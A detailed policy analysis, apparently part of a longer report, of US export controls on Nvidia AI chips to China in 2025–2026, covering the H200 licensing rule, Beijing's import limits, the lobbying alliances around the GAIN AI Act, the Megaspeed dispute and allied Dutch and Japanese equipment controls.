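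The volume cap depends on past American sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send China up to 500,000. AI Frontiers estimated that the cap might allow as many as 2 million, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than that.

BIS told the press that the tests would verify both performance and security, but the rule requires the laboratory to confirm only technical specifications, such as processing power and memory speed. A pass shows that the chip is no more powerful than the exporter claimed. The test doesn't cover the buyer, so officials rely mainly on the buyer's own account of how it screens its customers, though BIS reserves the right to check.

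BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from other countries, and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. An H200 from TSMC therefore gets the easier review only if it passes through the United States, where the laboratory can test it and the government can collect its tariff.

The rule only partly restores the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022. AI Frontiers reports that the administration planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best, as under the old scale, and by late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. But BIS wrote fixed numbers into the rule and limited it to products on sale in January 2026, so the gap will widen, as it did under Biden, unless BIS rewrites the rule. The volume cap is also new, since before the first chip rule ordinary Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best accelerators in any quantity without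 a licence.

### Beijing's limits on purchases

American approval did not guarantee a sale. By mid-January, David Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and had outfoxed American strategy, according to a headline in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). Washington eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then decided how many chips they could import.

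Chinese officials told several companies by July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for running models, according to a report by the technology publication The Information cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The first deliveries arrived in August under individual Chinese import licences. Most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

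In the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia's H200 sales to China were under 890 million dollars, less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue. The Hong Kong news service etnet's *英偉達確認向華交付H200芯片，惟銷售收入佔數據中心業務不足1%* (2026) adds that Nvidia had written off 400 million dollars of surplus H200 stock over six months. Licensed sales to China rose to 2.4 billion dollars in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's 107.6 billion dollars in data-centre revenue. The 2.4 billion dollars covers every licensed product in the H200's family, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), so sales of the H200 itself may have been lower.

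In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips could reach Hong Kong under an American licence but still need Beijing's approval to go further. If an H200 costs around 25,000 dollars, 2.4 billion dollars would pay for fewer than 100,000, so Nvidia probably had not recorded most of the stockpile as sales. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

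Chinese companies clearly wanted more chips than the licensed sales provided. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker but comply with the export rules. At list prices, the cards were worth over $35 billion, nearly fifteen times the licensed sales.

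On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips of this family to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's import limits could explain the halt, as could pressure in Washington, where BIS had released its rule on remote access a day earlier. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls.

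Supporters of sales can find encouragement in this episode because Beijing had to keep its own companies from buying chips they were willing to pay heavily for. Chinese officials would have had less reason to do so if Nvidia's chips did not hurt Huawei. But the episode also shows that Beijing can protect Huawei's home market without an American ban, which removes much of the supposed benefit of sales.

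### Would more sales have helped?

The argument that Nvidia needs Chinese revenue to fund its research looks weak at present. In the quarter to October, the company made 65.3 billion dollars in net income after spending 9.2 billion on operating expenses, which include research, and it returned 28.1 billion to shareholders. It can pay for all the research it wants without Chinese customers. Even Huang's 50 billion dollars a year would add only about 12 per cent to its data-centre revenue at the October rate.

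Some sales to China would also replace sales to other customers. In November 2025 Nvidia's management said that cloud companies had sold all their capacity and that memory and factory space were short. But Nvidia wrote off surplus H200s that other buyers evidently did not want, which supports Thomas Howell's view that the H200 competes little with Nvidia's newest chips for production. The revenue argument is stronger for smaller companies such as AMD, and would become stronger for Nvidia if the AI boom ended.

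H200 sales to China take customers from Huawei if it has chips it cannot sell, but if it already sells all it can make, they add to China's computing power. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argued that Huawei was selling all it could make, since it could not meet demand at home and exported no AI chips. That also weakens David Sacks's warning about Huawei winning markets in the developing world, at least for the next few years. H200 sales could still hurt Huawei by pushing down its prices or keeping engineers on Nvidia's software, but these effects are slower and harder to measure.

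The argument that countries that buy American chips will also adopt the rest of the American "stack" has held up less well. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, compared AI with 5G mobile networks, which many countries bought from Huawei because the West had no attractive package to offer. But a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment also has to use Huawei's 5G software, while the owner of an Nvidia chip can run any model on it. AI Frontiers found that 100 of 103 models Chinese developers created in 2024 were trained on American hardware. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the world's most popular open model family, and many of its users are Western companies running it on American chips.

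Dean Ball, the main staff author of the executive order on exporting the American stack, accepted part of this. He wrote that the United States might help pay for data centres abroad that end up running Chinese models. He suggested that American model developers build and run such data centres with the chip companies.

The same figures better support the narrower claim about CUDA, because they show Chinese developers still using Nvidia's chips two years after the controls began. However, it is unclear how much the United States gains from this dependence. It could threaten to cut off supply, but anyone arguing for sales has to oppose carrying out that threat. Chips already in China would also keep working after a cut-off, and DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips it imported before the rules tightened in 2023.

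China's pursuit of self-reliance predates the controls, so critics of sales say that they give China good chips in the meantime without changing its plans. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 fits the two-part plan that Allen described. Defenders of sales can reply that by then, after more than three years of American restrictions, including the halt and restart of H20 sales, Beijing had learned not to rely on American suppliers. It is unclear from events in 2026 whether Chinese officials would have been as wary without those restrictions.

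Some supporters of chip sales object to the charge as strongly as opponents of sales do. ITIF says that the Trump administration "wants a cut of the revenue for anything that goes over the fence" and that it should raise money through ordinary taxes. The charge does nothing for security, and by making Nvidia's chips more expensive it helps Huawei, which the policy was supposed to weaken. Even a 25 per cent charge on all $2.4 billion of licensed sales would have raised only $600 million. The charge also gave companies and foreign governments reason to think that a large enough payment could settle a security question.

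AI Frontiers favours renting out chips over selling them, because a sale brings in money only once, while an American data centre could charge foreign customers for years. It could also police those customers as some safety advocates want. Renting would not satisfy Beijing's wish for independence, and the remote access rule of November 2026 made it harder to rent from data centres outside the United States.

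### A target ratio of computing power

An April 2026 essay in AI Frontiers proposes a compromise that accepts chip sales to China but limits their number. The United States' stock of AI chips, weighted by how powerful they are, was somewhere between 9 and 12 times China's, and the essay proposes aiming for a ratio of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter version, in which sales stop whenever the ratio drops below 10 to 1.

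The permitted exports follow from a short calculation:

E = U ÷ R − C

Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 10. If the target ratio of American to Chinese computing power were 8, the United States could sell China 2.5 units, and if it were 9, about 1.1. Under Moolenaar's rule, which sets the target at 10, it could sell nothing because the ratio is already 10. The January rule sets no such total. It compares Chinese and American purchases of each product separately, so each new product that BIS approves would bring its own allowance.

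AI Frontiers would also limit sales to chips no better than the best that China makes in commercial quantities, which would rule out the H200 until Huawei catches up. A Chinese company could not raise the limit by building a few advanced prototypes. Nvidia could still compete for Chinese customers with similar hardware and better software, but China would not automatically get better chips each time American designers improved theirs.

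The main difficulty is measuring C. Analysts have to estimate legal imports, smuggling, how long chips last and Chinese production, and published figures for Huawei's production in 2025 differed by a factor of four. Small errors matter. If officials put C at 10 when it is really 12, a target ratio of 8 would lead them to approve 2.5 units instead of 0.5, and the true ratio would fall to about 7. Moolenaar has proposed that the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. AI Frontiers doubts that they are equipped for this kind of commercial research, and warns that a mistake in an annual figure would affect a year of orders for chips that last several years.

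If China's computing power were limited to a fixed share of America's, the limit would double whenever America's computing power doubled. That may be acceptable to someone who cares about the relative position of the two economies. It helps less with worries about a weapons laboratory or a dangerous model, because the computing needed for either does not rise when the United States builds more data centres. A limit on exports also affects China only if Beijing lets its companies reach it, and in 2026 they stayed far below the limit set by the January rule.

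## How these groups combine and split in Washington

Jensen Huang could argue for selling chips to China and Dario Amodei could argue against it, but neither had a vote. Congress, the president and a few government departments make chip policy, and people there with quite different aims have to agree on one text. A senator who worries about Chinese missiles and one who wants American start-ups to get chips sooner can vote for the same clause without accepting each other's reasons.

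### Bootleggers and Baptists

The American economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance in a 1983 article for the magazine *Regulation*. His example was laws that banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they disapproved of drinking on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because closing the legal shops for a day sent them customers. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers had money at stake. Yandle thought rules with both kinds of support tend to last.

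The two groups agree only on a particular wording, though. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described a case with far more money at stake in their 1981 book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*. American environmentalists wanted power stations to emit less sulphur. Mining interests in the eastern states wanted power companies to keep buying the region's coal, much of which is high in sulphur. Both could back a rule that made new power stations, whatever coal they burned, install scrubbers to remove sulphur from the smoke. A plain limit on emissions might have cleaned the air for less money, but many companies would have met it by buying low-sulphur coal from the West, so the eastern miners would have had no reason to support it.

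An alliance like this can break if someone redesigns the rule to serve only one partner, as an emissions limit would have done. It can also break if someone offers one partner a better deal, for instance by selling the bootleggers a licence to open a legal shop, which would leave the Baptists to fight alone.

Supporters of the controls include defence officials, AI safety researchers and human rights advocates, who act on principle, and cloud companies and AI developers, who gain financially if fewer chips go to Chinese competitors. Anthropic has both motives, because its chief executive fears what powerful AI could do and the company competes with Chinese rivals that are short of chips. The opposing alliance includes Nvidia, which wants the revenue, as well as free-market think tanks and critics of a new cold war, whose reasons don't depend on Nvidia's profits.

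Yandle's model helps explain who joins an alliance, but it can't show whether the rule is good. A chip control may protect American sailors even if Microsoft also makes money from it.

### The GAIN AI Act

The clearest alliance of this kind formed around the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025), usually called the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, first offered it in September 2025 with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and the Congressional Record (2025) printed their text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed the NDAA every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might never get a vote alone.

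The Act would have required chipmakers seeking a licence to export advanced AI chips to a "country of concern", such as China, to certify that American buyers had priority. According to a *National Review* report relayed by Senator Jim Banks' office in *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025), American customers would get a right of first refusal, and the seller could not have a backlog of American orders.

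Suppose Nvidia wanted to send 100,000 accelerators to ByteDance. It would first have to offer them to American customers, and if they took 60,000, at most 40,000 could go to China. If other American customers were still waiting for chips they had ordered, Nvidia could not get a licence for the remaining 40,000 either.

The backlog condition would have worked almost as a ban while chips were scarce, as the newest ones were in late 2025. If the AI boom had ended and the backlog had cleared, the condition would have stopped mattering just when Nvidia most wanted Chinese customers. This makes little sense as a military control, because an accelerator is as useful to a weapons laboratory when chips are plentiful as when they are scarce, but it suits an American company that wants more chips now.

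The Act's supporters gave reasons from nearly every camp:

- **Banks** argued that the United States should use American-made technology to strengthen its own economy and security before sending it to adversaries, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025). He combined the economic nationalists' reason with the security hawks'.
- **Warren** wanted small businesses and start-ups to stop waiting "in line behind China's tech giants", as she put it in the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*.
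- **Microsoft and Amazon** buy Nvidia's chips in enormous numbers and would have moved ahead of Chinese buyers. Microsoft supported the bill publicly, while officials in Amazon's cloud business told Senate staff privately that they did too, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Business Recorder.
- **Anthropic** had Amodei's reasons for keeping chips from China, and it also needs a lot of computing power itself.
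- **Oren Cass**, of American Compass, wanted the two economies separated, and a rule that put Americans first went some way towards the ban on chip sales that his think tank proposed.

Safety advocates also used the commercial argument, which would appeal to senators who don't fear dangerous AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI, published a letter to Senate leaders that called the Act "pragmatic, pro-innovation" and stressed priority for American customers.

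The cloud companies may have wanted an exemption from export licensing as much as a better place in Nvidia's queue. investingLive (2025) reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic favoured a provision to let "trusted entities" export chips without government licences, which would have helped them to run data centres abroad and might have given them an advantage over competitors. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* concluded that each company was looking for an edge over its rivals. Meta and Google took no public position. Google designs its own accelerators, so its place in the queue may have mattered less to it, though Amazon designs its own too.

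Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill therefore addressed a problem that did not exist. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reports that some officials saw no need for a law because the Commerce Department already had the power to enforce export controls. The analyst Angela Luna argued in American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* that putting domestic buyers first could harm American innovation, and that the country would do better to expand production.

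The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act for other reasons. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the measure. The administration feared that it would hinder sales of American chips worldwide and conflict with recent deals on sales to China. The administration also had a financial interest in the China sales, because it was due to take a share of the proceeds.

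The Senate kept the measure in its version of the defence bill, which it passed in October. Banks introduced it as a separate bill in November, with three Republican sponsors, including himself, and three Democratic ones. House and Senate negotiators then left the Act out when they merged their two defence bills. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia led the lobbying to remove it, with White House backing. investingLive put Nvidia's lobbying spending for 2025 at 3.5 million dollars by mid-November, and Banks later said it had spent 5 million.

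In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. A month later, BIS wrote a rule for those sales that forbade exporters to delay American orders, which is close to what Banks had asked for. As the officials had said, Commerce needed no new law to do this. But BIS can change or drop its condition on its own, whereas only Congress could have removed Banks's.

### Microsoft and the Diffusion Rule

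Earlier in 2025, Microsoft had campaigned against the AI Diffusion Rule, a different control on the same chips. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days, and it would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. In February Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote on the company's blog that the rule treated friends such as Switzerland and Poland as second-tier countries, and that customers who could not rely on American supply would turn to China. He asked the new administration to keep the rule's security standards for data centres but remove the caps.

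Those caps would have restricted Microsoft's own expansion abroad. The GAIN AI Act would have restricted what Nvidia could sell to Chinese companies, and its exemption for trusted companies would have made Microsoft's expansion abroad easier. Microsoft's two positions look consistent if it wants chips for its data centres wherever it builds them.

Smith could fairly answer that Poland, unlike China, is an ally, so a company might support one control and oppose the other on principle. The positions of two other companies make the commercial explanation more likely but do not prove it. Anthropic supported both the Diffusion Rule and the GAIN AI Act, and asked for a lower limit on what some countries could buy without a licence. Nvidia would have lost sales under both measures and opposed them.

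### What each group would accept

The table lists the aims discussed so far and what would follow from them. It is simplified, since few people in Washington hold only one of these views. The entries for cloud companies are partly inferred from the bills those companies backed.

| Group | Aim | What it would restrict | Sales for a fee | Other trade with China | When it would lift the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
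| Defenders of a "small yard" | Deny China's forces specific capabilities | Leading accelerators and the means to make them | No use, because a fee leaves the chip just as powerful | Keep most of it | If substitutes became common, relations improved, or officials could reliably identify civilian buyers |
| Advocates of the widest lead | Keep China behind in whole fields | Advanced chips and other foundational technologies | Opposed, because any sale narrows the gap | Keep much of it | No clear point |
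| Economic nationalists | Separate the two economies | All advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and much else | Opposed to the sale itself | Cut it broadly | Not even if China disarmed, in Cass's view |
| AI safety advocates | Limit who can build the most dangerous AI | Large quantities of the best chips, in any country without checks | Beside the point, though some accept monitored rental | Little objection | If inspectors could confirm safe development |
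| Human rights advocates | Stop supplying repression | Any useful item, to the organisations responsible | Opposed for those buyers | Keep it with everyone else | When the abuses stop |
| Cloud companies | Get chips and build data centres freely | Sales that delay their own orders | Little interest, unless supply is short | Keep it | When chips are plentiful |
| Chip companies and their allies | Keep revenue and Chinese dependence on American chips | Sales to military buyers | Nvidia accepted it, ITIF objects | Keep it open | Now, for ordinary buyers |

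Different offers from Beijing or changes in the market would therefore sway different parts of the alliance. Reliable inspections would win over many safety advocates and some defence officials, but few others. A glut of accelerators would remove the cloud companies' reason for supporting the controls, but nobody else's. If Beijing closed the camps and disbanded the surveillance system in Xinjiang, human rights advocates could ask BIS to remove the organisations it listed in 2019, but nobody else in the table would have reason to change position.

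A fee on chip exports gives nothing to the groups that want controls. The money goes to the government, which then has its own reason to approve sales.

A president can also trade a control for something unrelated. In November 2025 the administration suspended its new restrictions on affiliates of listed companies as part of a truce in which China suspended its latest limits on rare earths. American manufacturers who needed rare-earth magnets benefited. Supporters of the affiliates rule lost it even though the danger it was meant to address had not changed, and they were not part of the talks.

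### The dispute of November 2026

A year later, Trump administration officials were arguing publicly about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer. Press reports in 2025 had accused Megaspeed of illicitly sending advanced Nvidia chips to China. In December 2025 the company said there was "no evidence" of such exports. In November 2026 it said it took its duty to comply with American export law "extremely seriously", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

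A second allegation made the argument urgent. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nvidia's board opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, who resigned as chief executive on 12 November. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the espionage allegations unfounded and said they were meant to smear Beijing.

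Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department the next day, telling CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he said, a remark also quoted in The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. He said anyone wanting an explanation would have to ask Commerce.

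A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides on additions to the list by majority vote, so under the rules one department should not be able to hold up a listing that most others want. If Bessent was right, three of those five supported this listing. But Commerce chairs the committee and issues the rule that puts a decision into effect, which is presumably what he meant by the pen. None of the reports mentions a formal vote, so there may not have been one.

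Bessent said he was frustrated because Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. This seems to conflict with the administration's own policy. Trump himself had announced eleven months before that China could buy the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. Bessent may have meant that China should get no chips beyond the H100 and H200 generation. His larger complaint was about chips that reached Chinese companies through intermediaries, regardless of licensing policy. He also asked whether Nvidia had known who its customers were.

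The *New York Times* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips. It also reported that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Senators from both parties criticised Lutnick, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he should leave office.

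By 11 May, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records released on 19 November by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none of the approved chips had shipped by May. The Pentagon and Commerce were judging the same buyers by different standards. Tencent and Alibaba are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, although they deny that they belong there.

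On 16 November BIS released its rule on remote access. According to the press release, the Treasury wrote the rule at its own direction and that of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. The rule was still issued in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips* reports that Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called BIS's distancing from the rule unprecedented and thought it could mean that cooperation between departments on export controls had broken down. He also worried that it sent an ambiguous signal to businesses, allies and China.

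To explain the difference between Lutnick and Bessent, Trump said that Lutnick might have delayed the decision on Megaspeed to avoid making relations with China worse. If so, Commerce held back a control for the sake of diplomacy, much as the administration had with the affiliates rule. But Bessent, who led trade talks with China in 2025 and had as much reason as anyone to worry about Beijing's reaction, says he wanted the company listed.

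The departments' ordinary duties may explain more. Commerce exists largely to promote American business, while BIS, which is part of Commerce, restricts exports. A secretary who sees his main job as winning markets will treat a large Nvidia customer differently from how a defence official would. But the departments' duties normally differ in this way, and that has not usually led an agency to publish a rule that it credits to someone else.

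Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, thought the controversy about Huang had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The timing suggests that the controversy at least sped up the rule. But the House had passed a bill on remote access in January, and Mast said on 9 November, before Huang resigned, that the White House had already proposed language to Congress about Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres.

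On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) describes the listing as barring Megaspeed from American semiconductors. Nvidia reinstated Huang the same day. Lau and colleagues write that the board had said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, and that it reversed course after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors. In its announcement, quoted in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026), the board said that it had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that his return posed no national security risk.

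Within one week, the administration restricted remote access to Nvidia's chips and blacklisted one of Nvidia's large customers, and the president helped the best-known opponent of chip controls get his job back.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act

In his CNBC interview, Bessent said Congress did not need to act because the government had "all the authorities that we need". Officials had said much the same about the GAIN AI Act. By then, many lawmakers thought the problem was how the administration was using its powers, and they wanted laws requiring it to use them.

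They had three bills ready. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment and mainly concerns American allies. The AI OVERWATCH Act covers chip sales, and the Chip Security Act covers what happens to chips after they leave the country.

As introduced in the House, the AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China, and Congress could then block the licence with a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. But a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never blocked one this way.

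Later versions added a ban that would apply without Congress having to vote on each licence. According to Eastland, it would stop sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. A few days earlier, Lau and colleagues had described the ban on the most advanced chips as permanent. The Act would also limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, a provision that Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, supported.

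If Eastland's description is right, the ban would not affect licensed H200 sales. Warren, who leads the bill in the Senate with Banks, summed up the three measures as "Don't send chips to China", but this bill is narrower. Trump has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips. The Act would therefore change present sales little, and its main effect would be to stop Trump, or Nvidia's lobbyists, from changing the policy during the ban.

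The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to help detect any that end up in China. Its House sponsors include Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. In principle, the bill could attract almost everyone in the table. Belfield's plan for international inspections would require knowing where chips are, hawks would like to catch smugglers, and a company that could prove its chips had stayed in Malaysia would have a better case for selling more there.

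The chip industry still objected to making it compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", a phrase quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The article, by a former congressman, opposes all three bills and compares them with a 1998 measure he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American rules. He fears that foreign customers will now buy AI chips elsewhere, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

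His satellite history is a good warning about rules that apply to friendly customers. It is more relevant to the Chip Security Act than to the ban, because the satellite makers lost buyers in allied countries, and an allied buyer could resent a tracking device. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence against the ban, because Beijing was also keeping out H200s that Washington had approved.

The bills gained support quickly in November. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker of the House in January, and Mike Johnson, the current Republican speaker, both promised to work for the restrictions. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that Banks and Warren both cited the Nvidia controversy in calling for the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Senate's defence bill already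 contained all three measures, but the version the House had passed did not. The White House suggested additions without endorsing any of the bills.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. He gave it on 3 December 2026 after minimal changes to the text, according to people who spoke to Eastland. Neither Act was law yet, because Congress still had to pass the final defence bill and the president had to sign it. But both had got past the stage at which negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

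Several things had changed in that year. The GAIN AI Act threatened sales that the White House had just agreed to, while the new ban covers chips that Trump says he does not want to sell. Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, so it had less to lose in the short term, and it had lost influence in Congress. For the chips it covers, a ban also gives American buyers what the GAIN AI Act promised them, without certificates and queues. The controversy probably mattered most for the timing, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the election.

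Nvidia had begun to adjust before the vote. On 30 November it said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits. Its trade association had said tracking might not be feasible.

Scott also chaired a hearing on 3 December where Huang said the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had fought a bill to do that, and that Huang had called it "detrimental" to the United States. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, which he had made to reporters at the Capitol a year earlier, and did not know the details of the GAIN AI Act.

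## Why allied governments joined, and how far

The MATCH Act, the third bill in the defence package, would have US officials negotiate with allied governments over the chipmaking machines that their companies sell to Chinese factories, and then extend American controls to those companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments had already restricted some of these machines in 2023 under their own laws. Their stated reasons only partly match the US government's, which helps explain what they have resisted since.

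### Why Washington could not act alone

An analysis on JD Supra, a website for law firms' articles, estimated that the October 2022 rule could set China's chip industry back by a decade. China might have recovered in a couple of years if Dutch and Japanese companies had filled the gap left by American toolmakers, though both figures are rough guesses.

American law did not automatically cover the most important machine, ASML's extreme ultraviolet system. The United States claims authority over a foreign product sold to China if American parts exceed a set share of its value, normally 25 per cent, and ASML's machine fell below that limit. During Trump's first term, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo therefore asked the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop a sale to a Chinese customer. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, American officials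 showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and the machine never shipped. ASML has sold none of these machines to China since.

### The Dutch reasons

The Dutch cabinet adopted its own framework for exports of chip technology on 18 December 2020, almost two years before the first American chip rule but after the dispute over ASML's machine. Liesje Schreinemacher, the trade minister, described it in a letter to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022). The framework has three aims:

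- to keep Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable uses, such as military use or weapons of mass destruction
- to avoid undesirable strategic dependencies
- to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

Schreinemacher announced new controls on 8 March 2023 in a second letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), which repeated the aims but left out the reference to Western standards. Companies would need a licence to export the most advanced deep ultraviolet immersion machines and some equipment for depositing thin films. She called the choice "surgical", meaning that the government had kept it as precise as possible to avoid disrupting supply chains.

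Only the first aim is military. The third aim resembles Sullivan's wish for a large lead, except that the lead is Dutch and depends heavily on one company, ASML. This aim can be a reason for or against a sale, because refusing to sell a machine may keep a Chinese competitor from learning how it works but also costs ASML revenue that pays for research.

Derk Jan Eppink, an MP for the right-wing party JA21, asked why the March letter never mentions China. In their written exchange, Eppink and Schreinemacher (2023), *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, the minister answered that Dutch export policy was neutral between countries. Officials would judge each application by the product, its possible uses, the buyer and the destination, because the risk differs even between two sales to the same country. Under the American rule on equipment, officials start from the destination and presume that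 a Chinese-owned advanced factory should not get the machine.

Eppink also asked whether the machines might reach China through intermediaries. Schreinemacher thought this unlikely, because a buyer cannot simply install such a large and complex machine somewhere else, and it has to be set up by staff from the Netherlands, who need their own export licences. Accelerators are easier to divert because a smuggler can carry them in a suitcase.

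Schreinemacher would have preferred to control the equipment through an international list. The Netherlands belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on which dual-use goods to control. But its members, including Russia, decide by consensus, so she thought agreement unlikely. Instead, she used a European Union regulation that lets a member state add its own controls for public security or human rights. Other member states may then adopt the same controls, although she doubted that many would, since few of them make such equipment.

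Dutch companies also had practical reasons to want their government involved, because the American rule already affected them through their US subsidiaries and American staff. Schreinemacher was asking Washington to clarify what the rule meant for them and to limit unintended harm to fair competition. After China protested about the Dutch plan, Schreinemacher (2023) reminded parliament that Dutch trade with China had been worth 73 billion euros in 2021 and that Dutch companies would still need the Chinese market. She promised to keep explaining the policy to Beijing.

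The Dutch export rule on advanced chipmaking equipment took effect on 1 September 2023. Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher gave only "national security grounds" as the reason in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

### Japan's 23 machines

Japanese officials took longer to admit that they were planning anything. In late January 2023 the press reported that Japan, the United States and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict equipment sales to China. On 14 February a journalist asked Yasutoshi Nishimura, the trade minister, whether the restrictions would harm Japan, since China accounted for 33 per cent of the Japanese equipment industry's overseas sales in fiscal 2021. The journalist also mentioned a 1980s agreement with Washington that many Japanese blame for the decline of their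 chip industry.

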